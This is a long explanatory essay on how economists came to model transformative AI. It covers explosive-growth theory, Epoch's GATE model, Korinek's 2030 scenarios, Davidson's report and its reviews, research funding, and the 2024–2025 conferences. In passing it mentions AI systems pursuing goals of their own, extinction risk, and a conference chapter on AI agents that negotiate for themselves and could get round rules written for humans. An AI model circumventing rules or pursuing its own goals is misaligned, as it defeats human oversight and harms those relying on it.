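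AI could supply that workforce. If capital can replace researchers, research effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output. A doubling of technology then doubles the research effort, but the economy-wide estimate calls for an eightfold increase, so the feedback fades. Automated research would still raise long-run growth in technology, but only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If a doubling of technology calls for less than twice the effort, each advance adds more research effort than the next one requires, and growth accelerates. Research alone can therefore produce an explosion if λ > β. By the estimates in the table, semiconductors and AI software meet this condition, while the economy as a whole does not.

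Economists usually test the condition with historical data. As Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, they infer that automated research would set off an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than the inputs to research on them have grown. The computation AI software needs to reach a given capability has roughly halved each year, and this doubling in efficiency is slightly faster than the growth in the number of researchers. But the comparison ignores other inputs, such as the computing power researchers use for experiments. The figure for semiconductors also assumes that chip makers have learned nothing from other industries.

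Trammell and Korinek give further reasons why the past may be a poor guide. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, whereas a lab can use extra computing power to run one larger system or many copies of its most capable one. That would raise λ. On the other hand, researchers may need to learn from real economic activity, in which case millions of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would run short of things to learn from. Some experiments must be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. Companies may also invest less in research if they expect a rival's next invention to make their own obsolete within months. In some models, that last effect alone stops automated research from raising growth.

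Even when λ/β is low, growth could surge temporarily. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply within a few years, before the growing difficulty of finding ideas offset the increase. If the surge lasted long enough to produce machines that could do all other work, the acceleration would become permanent.

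### What counts as a singularity

When the feedback is strong enough, output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call a Type II explosion. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^x, where A is the level of technology and x is the net strength of the feedback, that date arrives after 1/(x × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With growth starting at 2 percent a year, it takes 50 years if x is 1 and 500 years if x is 0.1. A model can therefore produce a Type II explosion without implying anything unusual in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

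Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite output. A model with a singularity must stop describing reality at some point before the singularity. Ord also shows that the usual equations make singularities look easier to reach than they are. They assume that the speed of improvement depends on some power of A, which means that any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. If the speed is proportional to A log(A) instead, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

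Ord's more practical argument is that a singularity requires the time for each round of the feedback loop, in which one AI system helps build a better one, to shrink towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes at least a few weeks, progress can still be extremely fast, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. This weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for growth of 30 percent a year, which does not require the time per round to approach zero.

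### Feedback between research and the rest of the economy

A richer economy can also expand research more easily. Suppose machines do all research and also a share α of ordinary production, in Zeira's sense. Better technology raises output, and investment turns part of that output into more machines, some of which do research. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, doubling the level of technology leads to 2.8 times as many machines if α is one third, and to eight times as many if α is two thirds, which is the increase the economy-wide estimate requires. So even with that pessimistic estimate, growth explodes once machines do all research and more than two thirds of production, even if people still do the rest. But the calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so no human task can become a bottleneck.

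*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson (who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth), Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek, puts the threshold far lower. It models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive, with AI software and computer hardware as separate sectors. The model has two feedback loops, a technological one that runs through research and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, which in money terms means that a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

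Applying the condition requires only today's labour share, the degree of diminishing returns in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent the long-run growth rate doubles, so the last few percentage points before the threshold matter far more than the first few. The figures are probably this low because the model treats hardware separately, with much milder diminishing returns. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

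In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, full automation of software research, together with 5 percent automation everywhere else, leads to a singularity within six years. If the feedback is barely above the threshold, however, the singularity may take many decades.

Both the 13 percent and the six years rest on the assumption that human tasks never become bottlenecks. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, adding AI workers makes each further AI worker less useful, and the acceleration can fade. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but that fast enough automation of new tasks can offset them, as in the example where machines took over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. So the 13 percent is best read as the point at which an explosion becomes possible if nothing holds it back. Other economists doubt that this condition will hold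 in practice.

### Which kind of automation leads to which outcome

Trammell and Korinek sort the possible long-run outcomes by what AI automates. The table simplifies their classification and leaves out wages, which could rise or fall in several cases.

| What AI automates | Further condition | Long-run growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | No limit from natural resources | The growth rate itself rises exponentially | Falls to zero |
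| Production | Natural resources keep a small, fixed share of income | Higher, but steady | Falls to zero |
| Production of machines, while consumer goods still need labour | Elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods | The growth rate itself rises exponentially | Can stay constant |
| Research | λ below β | Higher, but steady | Probably stays above zero |
| Research | λ equal to β | The growth rate itself rises exponentially | Probably stays above zero |
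| Research | λ above β | Heads for a singularity | Probably stays above zero |
| Research | A firm limit on how much research can happen at once | Higher, but steady | Probably stays above zero |
| Research | Fear of being overtaken deters innovators | Could go either way | Probably stays above zero |
| Both | Very weak feedback, and resources keep a fixed share | Higher, and perhaps accelerating | Falls to zero |
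| Both | Any other case without a strict resource limit | Heads for a singularity | Falls to zero |

Automating production leads to fast growth under nearly any standard assumptions, and the labour share collapses. Automating research alone would most likely have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but it could also produce a bigger explosion than automating production would. If it did, people could keep a substantial share of income because their labour would still be needed in production. An economist who expects AI to replace scientists and programmers long before builders and nurses should therefore be less sure of explosive growth, and less worried about the labour share, than one who expects it to replace everyone.

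The third row is the one technical exception to the collapse of the labour share. If machines can build machines but consumer goods still need human labour in a particular way, growth can take off while workers keep their share of income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly 1.

The classification describes where an economy ends up, without dates or probabilities. Estimating when each outcome would occur requires assumptions about how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how much people invest.

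### GATE

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in 2025. It combines a standard growth model with estimates of how investment in chips and algorithms leads to more capable AI, and it calculates how much society should invest. Two of its developers, the economist Andrei Potlogea and the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, interpreted the results for a general audience in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

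This surprised them, because GATE does include bottlenecks. Its default value of ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. The simple formula for many tasks suggests an explanation, which is that bottlenecks limit how much a given amount of automation can raise output, but do much less to limit how fast output rises. With that elasticity, unlimited AI labour in 30 percent of tasks raises output to at most two and a half times its original level, if workers can move to the remaining tasks. An economy that reached this modest long-run ceiling in four years would still grow by 25 percent a year on the way.

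Potlogea and Ho think the default timetable, which has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, is extremely unlikely. So they added three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

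The model is weakest on investment. It implies that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The model's figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes it worth paying a great deal to automate their work sooner. Adding the first two obstacles only lowers the figure to around 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain the gap between the model and actual investment. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may see something the model leaves out.

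That gap also affects the growth results, which are driven partly by the enormous investment. GATE also omits slow adoption, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of AI companies, all of which would reduce growth. It omits rapid self-improvement in software and general technical progress, which would increase it. Potlogea and Ho conclude that near-certainty is unjustified in either direction. For example, they consider it too sceptical to put the odds below 1 percent that growth of over 30 percent a year will be possible this century.

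### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) looks much less far ahead, tracing three paths for the American economy to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, where Korinek now heads research on the economics of transformative AI. Charles Jones also co-wrote the 2017 growth paper, and the new model again has many tasks with an elasticity of 0.5.

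In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI performed about 1.4 percent of the work in the economy in mid-2026. The first five rows of the table are assumptions and the rest are results.

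| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks that uses AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
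| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first three assumptions account for most of the difference in growth. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that AI performs, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly that share, times the logarithm of the productivity gain from AI, times labour's 60 percent share of income. This comes to about 1, 3 and 13 percent respectively. Between the substantial and extreme scenarios, AI's share of the work rises 2.5-fold and the logarithm of the productivity gain from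 AI rises 1.8-fold, so how fast AI spreads matters somewhat more than how much better it gets. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

The labour share also depends on the fourth and fifth assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the work, does 90 percent of that alone and creates no new human tasks, so 27 percent of human work passes to machines. The labour share falls by about a quarter, from 60 to 45 percent. In the substantial scenario, only 7 percent of human work passes to machines on net, and the labour share falls by about the same proportion. AI that mainly helped people work faster could produce similar gains in TFP with a much smaller shift of income towards capital.

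Unemployment is the least certain of the results. It depends on how readily a displaced office worker can find a job as, say, an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past data that unemployed workers are only 17 percent as effective at finding jobs outside their own group of occupations as inside it. They use that figure in the modest scenario but cut it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, arguing that moving will be harder when so many people are trying to do it at once. That is plausible, but AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure it. In the extreme scenario, unemployment exceeds its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis, a little under 10 percent.

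In August 2026 they also surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. When they entered the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. These answers therefore imply faster economic growth than at the height of the dot-com boom.

Even the extreme scenario reaches only half the rate of explosive growth. It still meets the 2025 research agenda's definition of transformative AI, since TFP grows by 7.3 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The substantial scenario, with TFP growth of 2.3 percent, does not. Growth of 15 percent could not last in this model, because AI can take over at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive, and physical tasks would eventually hold output back. As in GATE, growth is high because AI is spreading quickly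 through the economy.

In the scenario model, the feedback from AI to research hardly matters. By 2030 it raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario, whereas in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues it brings a singularity within six years. Korinek is an author of both papers, and both use the same basic theory of research, in which ideas get harder to find, but they differ in what research can improve. In the scenario model, research spending takes up the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases that spending only in proportion to GDP. New ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI. The user enters AI progress as an assumption, so the model includes AI speeding up its own development only if the user assumes it. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI research produces better AI, which does more research. Korinek and colleagues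 say that the scenario model's estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

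## Who brought transformative AI into economics?

Anton Korinek co-wrote much of the work described so far, including the 2017 paper with Stiglitz, the review of growth models with Trammell and the scenarios for 2030. He was one of a handful of people who knew both mainstream economics and the organisations that worry about advanced AI. Members of this small group were reading one another's drafts several years before most economists took an interest in the subject.

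### The people in between

Korinek's early research was on financial crises. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) dates his change of direction to 2015, when he was watching AI improve quickly and had just become a father. Before joining the University of Virginia, he warned his future colleagues about the new direction, and they were supportive. He also worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford and studies how to manage the risks of advanced AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still listed it among his affiliations in late 2024.

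Korinek brought into economics questions that AI safety researchers were asking and economists mostly weren't, such as what happens if AI systems pursue goals of their own. He works at Anthropic and remains a professor at Virginia, where he co-directs an initiative on "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". He told Cole that fully automating AI research could bring a singularity as little as three years later, but also that AI does not yet show up in economy-wide figures.

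Philip Trammell came to the subject through Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, often with the distant future in mind. He later moved to Stanford. Growth theory is an obvious tool for anyone who cares about the distant future, because a small change in the growth rate outweighs almost everything else after a few centuries. Trammell sorted the scenarios that futurists discussed into cases a growth economist would recognise.

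Charles Jones of Stanford had developed much of the theory before there was any AI to apply it to. In a 2001 model, he used a feedback loop to explain why growth accelerated over thousands of years. People have ideas, better ideas help them produce more food, and more food supports more people, who have more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then raised incomes instead of the population, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could have ideas too, extra output could pay for more AI systems and the loop would start again.

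Some independent evidence supports the loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. This is suggestive, but five regions is a small sample.

Together, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal had the standing to get prominent economists to write about a subject that might otherwise have looked eccentric. Brynjolfsson runs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which paid for the drafting of the research agenda, with Trammell as one of two research assistants. Agrawal had helped to run the NBER's first AI conference. Agrawal and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson told the speakers in 2025 that economists should "radically increase our attention to AI".

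Alex Imas and Tom Cunningham became prominent in the subject later. Imas made his name as a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, studying how people make choices. Such research is useful for working out what customers would still want from a person if a machine could provide it. Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. One question in the research agenda was how far scores on technical tests correspond to economic usefulness, which an economist at an evaluator is well placed to study.

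### Open Philanthropy's check on its own forecasts

Tom Davidson, who was not an economist, made the most ambitious early attempt to connect the two fields. He had a degree in physics and philosophy and had worked as a data scientist at a startup, according to *Tom Davidson*, a profile by his present employer, Forethought. At Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky prompted him to investigate whether AI could cause explosive growth.

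The funder asked because Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, which are high odds for such an extraordinary claim. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so the forecast had to be wrong if economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100. Davidson was mainly testing whether economics ruled the forecast out. Passing that test is much easier than showing that explosive growth is likely.

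Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, summarises three arguments that it could. Growth has sped up before, so it might again. The feedback loop in Charles Jones's model could restart. Many standard growth models also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers.

The historical argument started from work by another colleague, David Roodman, who had fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The simplest version of the curve, extended forward, reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson noticed that Roodman's model predicted too much growth even for 2020, at 7.1 percent, so he built an alternative that starts from the actual recent growth rate. In his model, each time world output rises by a set factor, the growth rate is multiplied by a number drawn at random from history, with recent history weighted more heavily. The table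 gives the year by which the chance of explosive growth reaches 50 percent in each model.

| Earliest data included | Roodman's model | Davidson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Neither model puts the even-odds date in this century if the data start in 1600 or later. The historical case therefore depends on figures for the distant past, which are the least reliable. Roodman's model also fits the shorter series badly, so the later dates it gives for them are weak evidence.

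Davidson also looked for expert forecasts. In a 2018 survey, every economist questioned gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent. Davidson gave these forecasts limited weight because the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and because the survey had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned the possibility of advanced AI. Those objections are fair, but the survey was still the best available evidence of what economists expected.

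Davidson then estimated that if AI and robots able to replace human workers arrived this century, there was an 80 percent chance they would tend to cause explosive growth and a 25 percent chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which leaves a 60 percent chance of explosive growth. Allowing for the chance that such machines don't arrive in time, he put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. His central estimate was around 25 percent, though he called it unstable.

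Davidson thought stagnation more likely than explosive growth. His central estimate was a 40 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find. People who cite the report on explosive growth seldom mention this estimate. He also admitted to having done "very little research" on unforeseen bottlenecks, and economists attacked this part of the report.

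### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

Open Philanthropy published eight reviews of the report, four of them on the final version. The fullest published exchange is with Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who wrote the 2017 growth paper with Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and clear, especially on feedback loops, but still considered growth of 30 percent "very unlikely".

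He first objected to Davidson's use of history. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. But if early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows only that growth can increase by about 3 percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong.

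Jones's main argument was the bottleneck argument from the 2017 paper, with new examples. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent because food became so cheap. Computing has improved by more than 30 percent a year without speeding up the economy. Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough, because more machines don't always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them won't get anyone across town faster. That requires inventing a faster way to travel, and the experiments needed for inventions take time.

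An economy growing by 30 percent a year would also face political resistance, because it would keep making equipment and skills worthless, and their owners would try to stop the growth. Davidson accepted that this could cause long delays. He thought they would be temporary, since a region that allowed automation would soon outgrow the others, which would then have to copy it or become insignificant.

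They also disagreed about how much output would rise before bottlenecks limited it. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. Jones's answer requires an elasticity of about 0.37 in the same formula. Davidson's figure assumes that nobody changes jobs. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise eightfold.

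A fourfold rise allows about five years of 30 percent growth, and a 50 percent rise allows about a year and a half. By the end of the exchange, Jones accepted that 30 percent growth for a limited period such as a decade was more plausible than he had first suggested. Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it was supposed to last, and Jones pointed out that a century of it would make people 250 billion times richer.

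Another reviewer accepted that automating research could be very powerful but put the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero, even if AI could replace people in every task. The reviewer gave explosive growth in productivity about a 20 percent chance. The reviewer reasoned that output could grow more slowly than productivity because people whose pay doubled every seven years might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week. Spending would also shift towards whatever improved slowly, since people want only so many refrigerators. Davidson answered that average world income was only a sixth of the American level, so billions of people had a lot of catching up to do first. The reviewer thought this was a good counterargument.

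That reviewer harshly criticized extrapolation, using the example of a daughter who had tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed just over 100.

A more sympathetic reviewer calculated that, with growth of 30 percent a year, average world income would reach $4 billion a person in 46 years, about as much as Bill Gates's fortune had grown in a single recent year. The reviewer therefore thought a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but found it hard to see what people would want after that.

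Korinek reviewed an earlier draft of Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth*. He called it "really inspiring and thought-provoking" but questioned its measure of output, which counted only what was of value to humans. Davidson later credited the review with the idea that explosive growth might last longer in an economy that includes consumption by AIs and robots than it could in human consumption alone. Such an economy could grow very fast without benefiting people much.

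In a later online discussion, Davidson agreed that two of the reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, and said he still disagreed with them. He added that their reviews were more positive overall than a critic had implied. The economists mostly accepted the question and the models but rejected his probability estimate. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their willingness to engage is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. But the practice of publishing economists' reviews spread. Epoch AI published a review of its GATE model by the economist Ben Golub, who called it "an impressive achievement".

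### One paper's route into the journals

The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy institute, issued Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models as a working paper in 2020, and an economics journal published it six years later. The literature was still so small in the early years that the same few people wrote, cited and checked it. Davidson cited a draft of the review in 2021 to support the claim that models often predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers, and both Trammell and Korinek reviewed Davidson's report.

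In 2023 the paper became an NBER working paper, which made it visible to economists who would never have looked for it at a philosophy institute. This was not an endorsement, since the NBER circulates papers by its affiliated economists without peer review. In 2026 the paper appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics*, with Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" still in its title. The journal publishes surveys of research, usually by invitation, so its editors evidently thought by then that there was a field to survey.

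Trammell and Korinek deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, after the first version of their paper but before the NBER version, and economists could then try a fairly general AI system for themselves. Nordhaus's paper on the singularity had been slow to reach a journal, even though he had much greater standing than they did. Trammell and Korinek had a survey ready when other economists started looking for one. The survey gives no probabilities, so its acceptance isn't evidence of what economists forecast.

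### Who pays the economists

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in 2016, so it had a stake in what Davidson found. It later supported another long review of the arguments for explosive growth, on which Davidson and Korinek commented. A funder can shape a young field like this by choosing which questions to pay people to study, even if it doesn't influence any single conclusion. There is some evidence that Davidson's work was independent. He thought stagnation more likely than an explosion, and Open Philanthropy published comments from reviewers who thought his probabilities for explosive growth were far too high.

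The economist Shane Greenstein founded the NBER's initiative on digital economics and AI with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a charity that funds research. Sloan and Microsoft now support it, as Agrawal and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Microsoft sells AI and is a major investor in OpenAI. However, two professors, Catherine Tucker and Avi Goldfarb, lead the initiative, and the 2025 conference volume includes a chapter that Microsoft is unlikely to have asked for, on how powerful AI suppliers could leave the countries that buy from them worse off.

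People from the AI companies also wrote some of the chapters. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, co-wrote one on how firms will reorganise. Zoë Hitzig, who wrote another with Brynjolfsson, was an OpenAI researcher until she resigned in a *New York Times* essay criticising the company, as ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports. Google DeepMind employs economists too, and Anthropic published Korinek's scenarios for 2030.

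An AI company has mixed interests in this research, because it gains if investors expect AI to raise productivity enormously but may lose if voters expect AI to take their jobs. Korinek's extreme scenario, with growth of 15 percent and unemployment of 12 percent, serves the first interest and works against the second. Readers can check this kind of work by changing the model's assumptions, but they can't check a company's private records of how customers use its AI. Those records are a good reason for an economist to take a job at a laboratory, but an employer's control over publication also matters most for research that uses them.

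Economic research at OpenAI started out close to AI safety, in the AGI Readiness team that Miles Brundage led until the company disbanded it in October 2024. The economists then moved to Chatterji's group, according to Fortune (2024).

Cunningham left that group in September 2025. He had become frustrated with limits on what the team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left in the preceding months.

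Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that because the company is helping to bring AI into the world, it should build solutions to the problems AI causes as well as point them out. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's economists could publish an unwelcome result. The public account relies on leaked messages and unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much research OpenAI held back, or whether any of it would have changed what economists think about AI and jobs.

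## What did the conferences and programmes of 2024 and 2025 do?

Before 2020, economists had no regular place to present papers on machines that could do all human work. Between March 2024 and December 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and a few non-profit organisations gave them one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Workshop on the economics of transformative AI at Asilomar, California |
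| October 2024 | Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston |
| November 2024 | Draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal |
| June 2025 | Article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, with scenarios to 2050 |
| August 2025 | Summer course at Stanford |
| September 2025 | Workshop run by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI |
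| September 2025 | NBER workshop at Stanford |
| December 2025 | *The Digitalist Papers*, volume 2, with 21 essays |

### Threshold 2030

The Boston conference collected forecasts as well as ideas. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, invited 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, helped fund the conference. Participants came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, universities, the OECD and the United Nations.

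The organisers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the lowest level, AI would be a better version of the chatbots of 2024 and would still act only on instructions. At the middle level, it would outperform people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but need supervision. At the highest level, it would outperform people at all cognitive work and could do nearly any job. Participants then wrote about how each level would affect wages, prices, politics and law. For the highest level, their projections included unemployment as high as 40 percent, with governments paying everyone a basic income.

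Participants described an economic upheaval when working from the scenarios' assumptions, but when Metaculus asked them over the same two days what they really expected, their forecasts were close to business as usual. They forecast 9 percent fewer programmers and 6 percent more physicians in 2030 than in 2024, a moderate rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share.

They mostly attributed the difference to slow adoption. In a debate about the labour share, even people who expected AI to matter greatly thought that firms would not have installed enough of it by 2030 to change that share. But many expected serious harm in the longer run, including mass displacement in some industries. The forecasts therefore show little about what participants expected for 2040, and thirty invited guests are not a representative sample of the profession. The forecasts do show that economists can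 write at length about transformative AI without changing their near-term predictions.

### Nine Grand Challenges

Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank the Asilomar participants for suggestions on the research agenda. They argue that the research is urgent, partly because forecasts had moved so fast. In 2020, the median forecaster on Metaculus expected a general AI system in 2062. By 2022 the median forecast was 2042, and by late 2024 it was 2032. They argue that if economists wait for the technology to arrive before studying it, there might be too little time left to redesign taxes, welfare and education.

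Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the finished agenda, which has nine "Grand Challenges", through the NBER in 2025. The questions in the table paraphrase the fuller discussion in the 2024 draft.

| Grand Challenge | One of the questions |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Once workers are no longer scarce, will energy, computing power or something else limit output? |
| Innovation | Could AI make discoveries that people miss because nobody knows enough fields? |
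| Income distribution | Which jobs would remain, and could welfare systems built around employment still work? |
| Decision-making power | Does cheap information processing favour large firms and central control, or small firms and competition? |
| Geoeconomics | What can countries without advanced AI do to avoid being left behind? |
| Information flows | Will AI spread more knowledge or more misinformation? |
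| Safety risks | When would a risk of human extinction justify slowing AI down? |
| Human well-being | How would people find meaning if nobody needed them to work? |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies manage changes that may come suddenly and even reverse direction? |

Economists routinely study growth and income distribution but not safety, so the draft explains what they could contribute to it. They have long studied how to get an agent, such as a manager or a contractor, to act in its employer's interest, and AI alignment is a problem of the same form. They also have a standard account of why laboratories might race. The leading laboratory collects most of the reward while everyone shares the danger, so each laboratory has too little reason to be careful.

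The draft also proposes indicators to watch, because a transformation might show up in growth figures only after it was well under way. They include electricity prices, long-term interest rates, bankruptcies, the number of new firms, and how often statisticians have to create a code for a new industry. These indicators may prove the most useful part of the draft for settling disputes over forecasts, since people who disagree about 2040 can still agree in advance on what they should see first. In 2026 the agenda appeared again in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

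### Suspending disbelief

The NBER workshop took place on 18 and 19 September 2025. According to the NBER, each paper got 20 minutes, followed by 10 minutes for a critic and 20 for questions, which is a normal format for an economics conference. The assignment, to take Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" as given, was unusual.

Every chapter began from the premise of highly capable AI, whereas only two of the fourteen papers in Toronto in 2017 had considered anything so radical. Starting from this premise let specialists contribute without first becoming experts on AI. An economist who studies taxation can work out how shrinking wages would affect a tax system without knowing whether such AI will arrive. Contributors also didn't have to risk their reputations by predicting when it would arrive.

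The workshop did not test how likely the premise was, and the premise was incomplete. It specified how intelligent the machines were, but not how much they cost, how many the available chips could run, or whether they could legally act without a person in charge. Authors had to fill in these details themselves, which often affected their conclusions more than the machines' intelligence did. Combining the chapters into one picture of the future is therefore risky.

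### The sixteen chapters

Agrawal and colleagues arranged the conference volume in five parts, the first of which covers production and measurement. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb write there about what abundant genius is worth, and Benjamin Jones writes about the bottlenecks that would slow automated research. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz explain why official statistics could miss much of the change. GDP leaves out free digital services and captures improvements in personalised services badly.

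The chapters on markets start with Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton on the power of AI suppliers. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for themselves, and could get round rules that lawmakers wrote with human psychology in mind. Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors start from Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because finding partners and agreeing contracts is expensive. If AI agents could do both for almost nothing, much of the reason for having firms would disappear. Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamàs expect competitive advantage to move from clever staff to data, relationships and physical assets.

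In the part on workers, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre study real occupations and find that many of the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI are also well placed to adapt. They also find that 7.2 million American workers, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Pascual Restrepo models wages once machines can do all the work, and Betsey Stevenson asks what people would live for. Jens Ludwig and colleagues are more hopeful and describe algorithms that help people make the choices they would endorse on reflection.

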